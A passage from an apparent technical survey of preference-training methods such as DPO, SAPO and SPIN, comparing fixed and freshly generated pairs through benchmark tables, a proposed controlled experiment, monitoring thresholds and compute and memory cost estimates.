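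Progress can also stop without any exploitation. A judge whose errors are as large as the typical difference in quality between two responses ranks about 75% of pairs correctly. If training makes the responses more alike and halves that difference, the same judge gets only 65% right, and halving it again leaves 58%. Its labels therefore contain less and less information. If the judge's errors consistently favor something like length, that bias makes up a growing share of what the policy learns.

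This probably contributes to the plateau in self-labeled training, where the policy's errors affect both the responses and the labels. DICE suggests that reused prompts may have caused its third-round decline, but DPO with PairRM declined even with new prompts, so varying the prompts may not be enough. More rounds with the same labeler are unlikely to help once a second judge detects no improvement. New human comparisons, or an update to the reward model as in Mutual-Taught, at least add new information.

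### What to monitor

A few hundred held-out prompts are enough for most of these checks. The developer should sample new responses to them at regular intervals and compare log-probabilities with those from the original SFT model. The thresholds below are starting points, and the developer should adjust them after a pilot run.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and share of pairs in the right order | Loss stays near 0.69 and about half the pairs are in the right order, well after a reference update | Check whether the responses still differ in quality; stop or find better data |
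| The same two quantities | Loss is near zero and almost every pair is in the right order | Generate new rejected responses and shorten the buffer |
| Blind comparison of chosen and rejected responses | The rejected response wins a third of the time or more | Remove those prompts or let a judge assign the labels |
| Log-probability of chosen responses | It falls while the margin grows | Read new samples; if they are worse, add an SFT term or try SPACE's loss |
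| Response length, including the extremes | Average length changes by more than 25%, or very short responses become common | Return to an earlier checkpoint; update the reference or lower the learning rate if responses shrink, and correct the judge for length if they grow |
| Entropy on new responses | It falls steadily and repeated samples become nearly identical | Stop earlier and add harder or more varied prompts |
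| Gradient norm | It is close to zero, but the loss or the responses change suddenly | Raise the optimizer's epsilon and lower the learning rate |
| Scores from the training judge and a second judge | The first score rises while the second stays flat or falls | Keep the best checkpoint by the second judge and collect new human labels |

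## Comparing quality with training on fixed pairs

A developer can detect a failed run by monitoring it, but needs to train a second model on fixed pairs to find out whether generated pairs produce a better one. Yin and colleagues made this comparison with two base models and two losses. Their method, SAPO, won more often than it lost, usually by small margins, and other differences between the runs could explain much of its lead. Experiments in which a labeler ranks fresh responses provide stronger evidence for using them, but SAPO omits that ranking step.

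### SAPO's benchmark results

All the models were trained on the same 7,600 conversations. The DPO runs started from SFT models and the ORPO runs from base models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Setting | Training | Open LLM Leaderboard | IFEval | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ORPO | Fixed pairs | 66.57 | 49.69 | 7.37 | 9.65 |
| | SPIN | 65.24 | 48.34 | 6.96 | 14.85 |
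| | SAPO | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 | 9.72 |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO | Fixed pairs | 64.23 | 57.78 | 7.17 | 13.63 |
| | SPIN | 59.51 | 44.68 | 6.84 | 12.55 |
| | SAPO | 65.07 | 57.60 | 7.15 | 15.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | SFT only (start) | 62.1 (printed as 63.95) | 41.43 | 6.80 | 7.22 |
| | Fixed pairs | 63.26 | 45.50 | 7.04 | 8.94 |
| | SPIN | 64.38 | 45.90 | 7.32 | 10.35 |
| | SAPO | 65.21 | 48.28 | 7.38 | 9.73 |
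| Mistral-7B, DPO | SFT only (start) | 63.92 | 35.35 | 7.06 | 5.47 |
| | Fixed pairs | 63.63 | 35.33 | 7.18 | 5.41 |
| | SPIN | 64.57 | 38.65 | 7.00 | 4.15 |
| | SAPO | 64.68 | 44.60 | 7.38 | 11.20 |

The printed average for the Llama SFT model is wrong, since its six scores average 62.1. The printed figure makes DPO on fixed pairs look harmful, although DPO raised the average by 1.1 points.

SAPO has the highest leaderboard average in all four settings. With ORPO, it leads training on fixed pairs by about 0.8 points on both models. With DPO, it leads by about two points on Llama and one on Mistral. More than half of each DPO lead comes from the arithmetic test, GSM8K. On Mistral, training on fixed pairs lowered the GSM8K score from 44.9 to 41.0, while SAPO left it almost unchanged at 45.1.

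SAPO and training on fixed pairs score nearly the same on IFEval and MT-Bench when both use the ORPO loss. Rejected responses have little influence on that loss, so large differences would have been surprising.

The chat results are mixed. SAPO has a higher win rate than fixed pairs on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting, but on Llama the lead is less than one point, which is within the usual standard error. SPIN beats SAPO in both Llama settings, by five points with ORPO. Yin and colleagues reply that AlpacaEval 2 consists mainly of single requests, while their training data consists of longer conversations, and they recommend MT-Bench instead. SAPO does score higher than SPIN on MT-Bench's second turn (7.14 against 6.54 in the Llama ORPO setting). But every conversation begins with a first request, so the five-point deficit on AlpacaEval 2 still matters.

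### Weaknesses in the comparison

SAPO's largest gains on IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 are on Mistral with DPO. The starting Mistral model probably often failed to end its answers, which averaged 8,193 characters on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 1,200 for the Llama SFT model. Training on fixed pairs reduced the average only to 7,937 characters, while SAPO reduced it to 2,789.

Generated responses may have helped here because they contain the policy's own faults. If the policy often fails to stop in time, B′ continues past the point where the good response ends, and the loss penalizes the extra text. Rejected responses from other models probably ended normally, so training on them couldn't correct this fault. The advantage is real, but a developer would normally fix such a fault during SFT. SAPO's gains on these two benchmarks were also much smaller with DPO on the Llama model, which was less prone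 to the fault.

The amount of training also differs. SAPO ran for four epochs and DPO on fixed pairs for three. ORPO on fixed pairs ran for three epochs on Mistral and four on Llama. SAPO and fixed-pair training therefore ran for the same number of epochs only with ORPO on Llama, where SAPO leads by 0.8 points on the leaderboard, 0.7 on IFEval, 0.08 on MT-Bench and 0.07 on AlpacaEval 2. SPIN ran for four rounds of three epochs each.

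In the DPO settings, SAPO also refreshes its reference model from the teacher, while standard DPO keeps the reference fixed. When Yin and colleagues froze the reference on Llama, SAPO's lead on the leaderboard shrank from 2.0 points to 1.2, and its IFEval score fell to 44.34, below the 45.50 from training on fixed pairs. TR-DPO showed that a moving reference can improve training on fixed pairs too, so this part of SAPO's gain doesn't depend on generating responses.

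These comparisons, like the ablations, use single runs, so leads of less than a point are hard to interpret. SAPO also benefits from GPT-4 Turbo's earlier assessment of the dataset, so comparative labels still played some role.

The most important missing comparison is with a model that only continues SFT on the chosen responses. Without it, nobody can tell how much of SAPO's improvement comes from the rejected responses, which are the only responses SAPO generates.

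### What generated rejected responses add

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* provides this missing comparison for a similar method, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. It also gives a theoretical reason to expect little difference from SFT. For a pair with margin $m$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

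When $\beta$ is small, the margin stays near zero and $\sigma(-m)$ is close to one half. The rejected responses then cancel out on average. Making one response less probable frees probability for all the others, and over responses drawn from the policy itself, these losses and gains balance exactly. What remains is the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, plus a weak penalty that comes from small variations in $\sigma(-m)$:

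$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

SAPO departs from this result in two ways. The policy didn't write the shared ending C after B′, so C's contribution doesn't cancel. And if an older model wrote the rejected responses, they push the policy further from that model on average, rather than averaging to zero. A buffer could therefore speed up a change already under way. The push should be small in SAPO, where pairs are probably a few dozen steps old at most, and larger in SPIN, where they can be thousands of updates old.

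The paper's experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after SFT. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the top-ranked one served as the chosen response. The table also includes the paper's results for ordinary DPO, which paired the same chosen responses with the lowest-ranked of the five. All scores are averages of three runs.

| Prompts | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
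|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2 | More SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| | DPO, policy writes rejected | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| | DPO, fixed pairs | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | More SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| | DPO, policy writes rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
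| | DPO, fixed pairs | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Generating the rejected responses gave better scores than SFT in nine of ten comparisons, but the difference was less than a point in all but one. Training on fixed pairs gave better scores than training on generated ones in eight of ten, by as much as four points on TruthfulQA. This is the opposite of SAPO's leaderboard result. The paper doesn't discuss the comparison between fixed and generated pairs, and the runs may have used different settings. Still, the result makes sense, because a labeler has judged the last-ranked response to be worse, while an ordinary sample from the policy is only assumed to be.

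This is strong evidence that SAPO's rejected responses may add little beyond SFT. It is not conclusive, because SPIN clearly beat further SFT in its original experiments, though not in Li and colleagues' later ones.

### A cleaner test of fresh responses

To measure the effect of freshness, an experiment should change when the responses are generated and keep the source and the labeler the same. Lanchantin and colleagues came closest to doing this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. The offline run also used the model's own responses, all generated by its starting version, so a different source can't explain the gap between that run and the others.

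One set of experiments covered math and another covered general requests. In math, a program compared each answer with a reference solution, and each pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy on three sets of test problems, averaged over 50 sampled solutions per problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
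| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained about 6 points and online DPO about 11. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates did as well as refreshing it at every update. The standard errors are between one and two points on Math500 and about half a point on NuminaMath, so the gap between offline and online DPO is clear on both. On AMC23, the standard errors are four to seven points, too large to rank the methods. All these standard errors measure variation between samples from a trained model, not between training runs.

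For general requests, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the final models.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
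| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The paper swaps the headings of two of these columns. Its later results for the same models, and the format of its error ranges, show that the order above is correct. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore 62.8%, and the 60.1% printed under that heading is an Arena-Hard score. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, because the online and semi-online models beat the offline one in every column.

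Each experiment has a flaw that the other avoids. In math, the offline run kept its reference model frozen while the other DPO runs updated theirs, so this difference may explain part of the gap. In chat, every run kept the reference frozen, but the training set had only 1,000 prompts. At 32 prompts per step, a full run of 1,500 steps goes through them about 48 times. The online model gets a new pair each time a prompt repeats, while the offline model gets the same pair. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the harm from repetition by keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score, but the offline model still learned from far fewer distinct responses. A stronger offline run would generate dozens of pairs per prompt at the start.

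Neither flaw can explain both gaps, so fresh responses probably help. The math result is a more reliable measure of the benefit because, in chat, the training and the benchmarks reward similar qualities, including some that users may not care about. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 43.5%. But the online model solved only 35% of Math500 problems, while the larger model solved 67%.

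These results are more relevant to SAPO's buffer than to its central idea. In math, responses up to 100 updates old worked no better or worse than fresh ones, which suggests that a buffer covering a few dozen steps is safe. A labeler examined both responses in every run, so the results don't show that refreshing only the rejected response is useful.

### Explanations for the gap

Most of the proposed explanations for why fresh responses work better involve coverage. A fixed dataset may contain none of the best responses the policy could write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that, in a simplified model that treats each response separately, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response missing from the dataset. Real networks share weights between responses, so that probability can change, but the data doesn't control whether it rises or falls.

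Sampling from the policy extends coverage as training goes on. In Kim and colleagues' theory, this needs no special exploration, but if a batch is below a certain size, the update may not improve coverage.

Better coverage of the policy's possible responses doesn't correct errors in the preference labels. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows that the difference between the objectives of online DPO and RLHF disappears as the samples cover everything the policy might write. Online DPO then also has RLHF's main weakness, a reward model that may be wrong about unfamiliar responses.

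Another explanation is that offline training only weakly limits how far the policy moves from its reference. DPO is supposed to keep the two close, but it measures the difference only on responses in the dataset. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) argues that this control fails once the policy has moved far enough to write quite different text. It proposes reweighting the fixed pairs so that they approximate samples from the current policy. If this works well enough, it provides some of the benefit of online training without generating new responses. As with replayed answers in reinforcement learning, reweighting becomes less effective as the current policy moves away from the one that produced the data.

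The source of the two responses also matters. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained small chat models on 60,000 prompts with different kinds of pairs. For some pairs, a reward model selected the best and worst of five responses from a single model. Others combined one response from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B, and either the reward model chose the better response or Gemma's always counted as better. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

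| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The model's own responses, ranked | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma's responses, ranked | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral's responses, ranked | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma against Mistral, ranked | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma always preferred to Mistral | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The model's own responses were by far the best source for Llama 2. Huang and Goyal compare this result to earlier findings by Tang and colleagues in 2024 (a different Tang from the one who worked on *ReTeach*). Always labeling the same source's response as preferred worked worst for both models and left the smaller one below its starting point. The reward model disagreed with about 30% of those labels. The two sources also differed in style, and the trained models picked up irrelevant habits such as Gemma's use of emojis.

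SPIN and SAPO belong in this last category because they always prefer the dataset's response. SAPO's segments may reduce the problem, since a rejected response that shares most of its text with the chosen one has fewer irrelevant differences. Huang and Goyal measure this with the ratio of the difference in reward to the difference in wording and probability. Across their models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. But shortening the rewritten segment may also reduce the difference in quality, and SAPO's ablation found little difference between segments and whole responses.

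*CroCo* (2026) also found an advantage for a model's own responses. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from training on pairs written by a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. Training on its own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to who wrote the responses rather than to their quality. The Aya model is much smaller, though, so a cleaner test would match the two sets of responses for quality.

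### When fixed pairs are enough

Better fixed data can bring larger gains than those reported for SAPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested this on UltraFeedback prompts. With the worst response always used as the rejected one, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest of five quality levels to the highest increased the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always used as the chosen one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response varied. In another test with identical chosen responses, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added at most 1.4 points. A developer with a limited budget should therefore improve the chosen responses before building a system to refresh the rejected ones.

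Whether a method beats training on fixed pairs also depends on which fixed dataset it is compared with. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets using the same training settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average over 14 benchmarks was 50.1 after SFT and between 50.2 and 54.0 after DPO, depending on the dataset. In four of the datasets, a separate reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels.

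They then built a mixture called UltraMix by keeping pairs with clear prompts and labels consistent with the reward model's scores, removing duplicates, and adding back some math, code and instruction-following examples that the filters had cut too heavily. UltraMix was 30% smaller than the best original dataset and raised the Llama average to 56.0. It beat all five original datasets on each of the seven other models they tested. On Llama, its gain of about two points over the best original dataset is as large as SAPO's biggest lead on its own leaderboard average, although the benchmarks differ.

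Replacing a small share of a good fixed dataset with fresh data can improve results. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% gave no further improvement. TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points in the high-quality case.

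Fresh responses can give worse results than fixed pairs if the labeler can't judge them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with labels from a weaker model. This worked consistently better on fixed pairs than on responses generated during training. The weak model had learned to label text like the fixed pairs, and the policy's new responses became less and less like that text. A developer with a weak labeler should either keep the data fixed or update the labeler along with the policy.

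### What developers use

Model reports show no general move away from fixed pairs. They are weaker evidence about quality than a controlled experiment, because developers also choose methods for cost and convenience, but they do show which methods developers find practical.

*Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few direct comparisons in a released model, a speech model also called Voxtral from the French company Mistral AI. For online DPO, the policy generated two responses to each audio prompt, and a text reward model ranked them using a transcript. The table gives results on Mistral's own speech-understanding test and on English transcription.

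| Model | Training | Helpful answers | Grade out of 5 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | SFT only | 83.5% | 3.92 | 6.77% |
| Mini | Offline DPO | 84.9% | 3.92 | 6.78% |
| Mini | Online DPO | 85.6% | 4.08 | 6.79% |
| Small | SFT only | 86.6% | 4.16 | 6.31% |
| Small | Offline DPO | 87.3% | 4.19 | 6.32% |
| Small | Online DPO | 88.3% | 4.38 | 6.50% |

The online models did best on both measures of quality. Their leads over the offline DPO models in the share of helpful answers are within one standard deviation of the judge's repeated scores, but their leads in grade are larger. Mistral released the online version of Mini. For Small, it kept the SFT model as the default because online DPO had made transcription slightly worse.

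Other developers build fixed datasets for their models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate DPO datasets for its 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, which the developers also released. *Jais 2* (2026) reports using both DPO and GRPO to train Arabic-centered models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Mixtures of fixed and fresh pairs are also common. For the Hebrew model in *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), the developers began with 150,000 pairs from a public dataset, used their own model to write new responses for 15% of the final set, and added examples of specific behaviors, for 260,000 in all. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tests offline DPO, online DPO and several combinations of the two. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that developers who use both kinds of data in sequence usually finish with the fresh pairs, probably because fresh responses are meant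 to correct the mismatch that fixed pairs leave.

Generating responses once with the developer's own model is a useful compromise when each response takes a long time. After SFT, the research agent in *OffSeeker* (2026) made several attempts at each task. The developers paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones and trained on about 21,000 such pairs. The responses came from the policy that preference training started from, and no training step had to wait for a long search. Lanchantin and colleagues' math results suggest that generating responses once this way gives about half the benefit of refreshing them during training, though the share may differ for agents.

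### A fair test of the teacher and the buffer

None of these studies shows whether SAPO's averaged teacher or its buffer improves a model. A fair test would use the same chosen responses in every run and change only the rejected ones. The seven runs below would distinguish between the main explanations.

| Source of rejected responses | Buffer | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT on the chosen responses) | None | The gain from good responses alone |
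| The dataset | None | Ordinary training on fixed pairs |
| The starting model, generated once | None | The value of the model's own text without freshness |
| The current policy | None | The value of freshness |
| The current policy | 2,000 pairs | The effect of the buffer |
| A teacher with a decay of 0.94 | None | The effect of the teacher |
| A teacher with a decay of 0.94 | 2,000 pairs | Whether the two work better together |

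The decay is 0.94 rather than SAPO's 0.5 because SAPO's teacher is almost identical to the policy and would hardly change the result. If the teacher updates at every step, a decay of 0.94 gives its weights an average age of about 16 steps, close to the average age of the pairs in a 2,000-pair buffer when each step adds 64. Comparing the two would then show whether it is better to average old weights or to store old responses at about the same staleness. SAPO with its published settings could be an eighth run.

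The runs should use DPO, since ORPO gives rejected responses too little influence for a difference to show. They should all rewrite whole responses, not segments, because rewriting segments would add another difference from the fixed pairs. Every run needs the same batch size, number of updates and rule for the reference model, which should preferably be frozen at first. The developer should tune the learning rate separately for each method, with the same number of trials, because a rate that suits fixed pairs may be too low or too high for generated ones.

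The chosen responses should come from people or a strong model, without a ranking step to select the best. The fixed-pair run also needs rejected responses, so the developer should collect a second response to each prompt and have graders compare the two. Graders will sometimes prefer the second response, but the first should still be labeled as chosen. The developer should then repeat the fixed-pair run with the labels on those pairs reversed, to measure the effect of the ranking. All the other runs would use the same chosen responses.

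The number of repeats needed depends on how much scores vary between training runs. Suppose the true effect is 0.8 points on the leaderboard average, which is SAPO's lead with ORPO, and the standard deviation is 0.5 points. Running each of the four combinations of generator and buffer with four random seeds gives eight runs with a buffer and eight without, enough for a better than 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the same test needs about 25 runs on each side, so a few pilot runs should come first to estimate the standard deviation.

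Evaluation should combine blind comparisons between the trained models with automatic tests such as IFEval and GSM8K. Comparing the models directly is more sensitive than comparing their win rates against GPT-4, which can be so low that most prompts don't help distinguish the models. People should grade a sample of the comparisons, and none of the prompts should have been used to choose settings or checkpoints.

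## Counting the cost

Giving every method the same number of updates makes a test of quality fair, but it doesn't account for the resources each update uses. One method may need a new label, several new responses and an extra copy of the model at each step, while another reads a pair from a file. The main requirements of preference training are labels, generated text, memory for copies of the model, and time that processors spend waiting. Reducing one often increases another, so "more efficient" means little unless the report specifies which one fell.

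### SAPO's efficiency claim

Yin and colleagues argue that SAPO needs no rejected responses in advance, that segments take less time to generate than whole responses, and that training can start without waiting for a whole dataset of new text. They also say SPIN takes longer to train. They trained every model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs but report no running times, so their claims about speed are hard to check.

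| Cost | DPO on fixed pairs | SPIN | SAPO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | One comparison per pair, before training | None | None |
| Generated text | None during training | A whole response per prompt in each round | A segment per prompt in each epoch |
| Extra model copies | A reference, or none if its log-probabilities are stored | The same | A teacher and a reference |
| Waiting | None for generation | A long pause before each round | A short pause at every step |

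SAPO is clearly cheaper than DPO in labels, provided that the developer already has good responses. It is more expensive in the other three.

The comparison with SPIN depends on the settings. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, SPIN made 12 passes over the data and SAPO made four, so SPIN would take about three times as long to train even if generating text took no time. Both methods generate 30,400 rejected texts, one for each of 7,600 prompts in each of SPIN's four rounds or SAPO's four epochs. SAPO's texts are shorter, but most of the difference in training time probably comes from the number of epochs.

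### A budget for generated text

At 256 tokens per segment, SAPO generates at most 7,600 × 4 × 256 tokens, or about 7.8 million. The total may be lower because a segment near the end of a response can be shorter. The average segment would have about 174 tokens, and the total would be about 5.3 million, if every response had 400 tokens, the cut were equally likely to fall anywhere, and the teacher wrote only as many tokens as it replaced.

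The table compares this budget with other ways of using the same prompts, assuming that whole responses average 400 tokens.

| What the model generates | Number of texts | Tokens each | Total tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rejected response per prompt, once before training | 7,600 | 400 | 3.0 |
| SAPO's segments | 30,400 | Up to 256 | 7.8 |
| Whole rejected responses over four epochs or rounds | 30,400 | 400 | 12.2 |
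| Two responses for a judge to rank, over four epochs | 60,800 | 400 | 24.3 |
| DICE's 16 responses per prompt, over two rounds | 243,200 | 400 | 97.3 |

Segments save at least a third of the tokens here, and more than two-thirds if responses average 800 tokens. They save nothing when the prompt is at SAPO's maximum of 1,792 tokens, because the overall limit of 2,048 leaves only 256 for the response. Chen and colleagues' DICE generates 12 times as many tokens as SAPO.

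Generation is a small part of the total arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to read or write a token and $6N$ to train on one. The next table applies this rule to an 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,000-token prompts, 400-token responses and four epochs. The unit is the EFLOP, or $10^{18}$ operations.

| Work | DPO on fixed pairs, frozen reference | SAPO with DPO |
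|---|---|---|
| Training the policy | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Computing the reference's log-probabilities | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| Generating segments, including reading the prompts | 0 | 0.67 |
| Total | 4.43 | 6.12 |

SAPO needs about 38% more arithmetic for the same number of updates, and running the reference model accounts for more of the increase than generating text does. With fixed pairs and a frozen reference, a developer can compute the reference's log-probabilities once and store them. SAPO has to keep computing them because the rejected responses and the reference both change.

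### Why short segments can still be slow

Generating text takes longer than the number of arithmetic operations would suggest, because a model writes one token at a time and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each token. One read can serve many responses, so generating in large batches is much faster per token.

SAPO could spend longer generating than SPIN while writing fewer tokens, because SPIN can generate in larger batches. Suppose SAPO adds 64 pairs per step, and each of eight H100s writes eight segments at once. Each token takes about 5 milliseconds, mostly to read 16 GB of weights, so a step's segments take 1.3 seconds, and 475 steps take about ten minutes. SPIN can generate 256 responses at once on each GPU. A token then takes about 19 milliseconds, because the GPU also has to read the stored context of every response, but all 30,400 whole responses take only about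 two minutes. These are ideal figures that leave out reading the prompts and software delays.

The replay buffer makes it easy to reduce this time. Pairs already stay there for about 15 steps on average, so the teacher could write 640 segments every ten steps instead of 64 at every step. By the same estimate, this would cut the time from ten minutes to about two.

The choice of software can matter more than the length of the generated text. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared vLLM, a library built for generation, with Hugging Face Transformers, a common training library. With a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM generated text 12 times as fast, a far larger saving than replacing a 400-token response with a 256-token segment.

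### Memory for the extra copies

At 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes, so each extra copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB. The ORPO version of SAPO needs one extra copy, the teacher. The DPO version needs a teacher and a reference, which together take about 32 GB if they are separate copies.

The teacher and the reference can share a copy only if they always have the same weights, so the reference must change whenever the teacher does. Yin and colleagues refresh the reference from the teacher "periodically", without giving the interval. If it is longer than the two steps between teacher updates, the teacher will change while the reference stays fixed, so each needs its own copy. A developer could also copy the policy at intervals and use that copy for both, as BPO does. This saves 16 GB but gives up averaging.

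Sixteen bits may also be too coarse for computing the average. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring values around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. At the learning rate of Yin and colleagues' DPO baseline, one step changes a weight by roughly 0.0000005, so rounding would erase most teacher updates. Storing the average at 32 bits avoids this but takes 32 GB. It can be kept in ordinary memory, with only a 16-bit copy on the GPU. Even so, that copy would be nearly identical to the policy in SAPO, since about 99% of weights around 0.02 would match after rounding.

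Earlier evidence also gives little reason to use an averaged generator. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Calandriello and colleagues, which found that learning from an averaged model's responses was equal to or worse than learning on-policy.

The extra copies matter less on large machines. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with Adam typically takes about 128 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer data, and eight H100s usually have 640 GB in total. Generation also needs working memory, about 17 GB for 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens with Llama-3-8B, which is slightly more than another copy of the model. The buffer's memory use is negligible, since 2,000 pairs stored as token IDs fit in about 33 MB.

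A developer with one GPU can train LoRA weights instead. The policy, teacher and reference then share one frozen base model, and the teacher needs only its own add-on weights, often well under 1 GB.

### Generating and training at the same time

SAPO's algorithm alternates between generating and training, so each stage has to wait for the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues removed most of this waiting in online DPO by giving each stage its own GPUs. While the training GPUs train on one batch, the generation GPUs generate the next using weights that are one step old.

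If generation takes time $G$ and training takes time $T$, a step takes $G + T$ when they alternate and at best the longer of the two when they overlap. Overlap can therefore halve the step time, but only if generation and training take equally long.

The main test trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot on eight H100 GPUs, with one generating responses and seven training. Generating and training at the same time, rather than in turn, reduced compute time from 230 to 142 (probably minutes). The models trained each way both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. On grade-school math, the overlap cut the time for a 1-billion-parameter model from 218 minutes to 129, and the model solved 52.6% of problems instead of 52.2%.

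The paper describes chatbot training as about 40% faster and math training as about 70% faster, but the first figure is the reduction in time and the second is the increase in speed. The reductions in time were similar, at 38% for the chatbot and 41% for math. The slower chatbot run left seven GPUs idle during generation, and Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimized synchronous software would probably outperform their setup.

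Overlap makes the data slightly off-policy, so they also tested how much staleness each method could tolerate by generating up to 64 batches before updating the generator. Online DPO tolerated stale data better than two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and RLOO, and was the only method with which the policy still learned a reasonable amount at 64 batches. Larger policies tolerated stale data better, but larger reward models did not help. A developer can therefore update the generator somewhat less often, especially since Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference in quality between refreshing it every update and every 100 updates.

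Generation and training rarely take equal time. When generation was slower, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained two or three times on each batch. This raised the win rate per generated response for the two smaller models, but the policies drifted further from their starting points. When training was slower, they generated four responses per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and worst. The policy reached the same win rate in about half the training steps, but again drifted further. Lanchantin and colleagues assigned 32 GPUs to training and eight to generation from the start.

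SAPO is well suited to overlap because its buffer lets the teacher add pairs on one GPU while the policy learns from stored pairs on the others. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a similar arrangement with a different loss. It reports speed-ups of at least four times on tasks including preference tuning, with online DPO among its baselines.

### Replacing new text with old

Overlapping generation with training stops helping once generation takes much longer than training, because the training GPUs still run out of data. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generation takes around 80% of the time in reinforcement learning for language models. When new answers run out, its system trains on recent ones from a replay buffer.

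ReFlow trains mostly on new answers when enough are ready. Otherwise, it fills up to half of the batch with answers it has already used and gives them half the usual weight, so old answers carry at most about a third of the total weight. The buffer discards any answer more than one model version out of date. ReFlow also moves GPUs between generation and training as the workload changes, which took six to nine seconds in a test on 32 GPUs.

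On math and agent tasks, ReFlow's throughput was 1.07 to 2.06 times that of existing systems. With Qwen3-8B on 32 GPUs, training GPUs were idle 15.5% of the time, down from 55.8%.

Throughput overstates the gain because it counts every token used for training, including replayed ones. If generation is the bottleneck and half of each batch is replayed, throughput can double without the system generating new text any faster. The time to reach a given reward is a better measure, and ReFlow still reached rewards similar to the other systems' in less time with Qwen3-8B on math and Qwen3-4B on coding. Tian and colleagues don't test the full system with only replay removed, so some of the improvement may come from moving GPUs and scheduling requests better rather than from replay.

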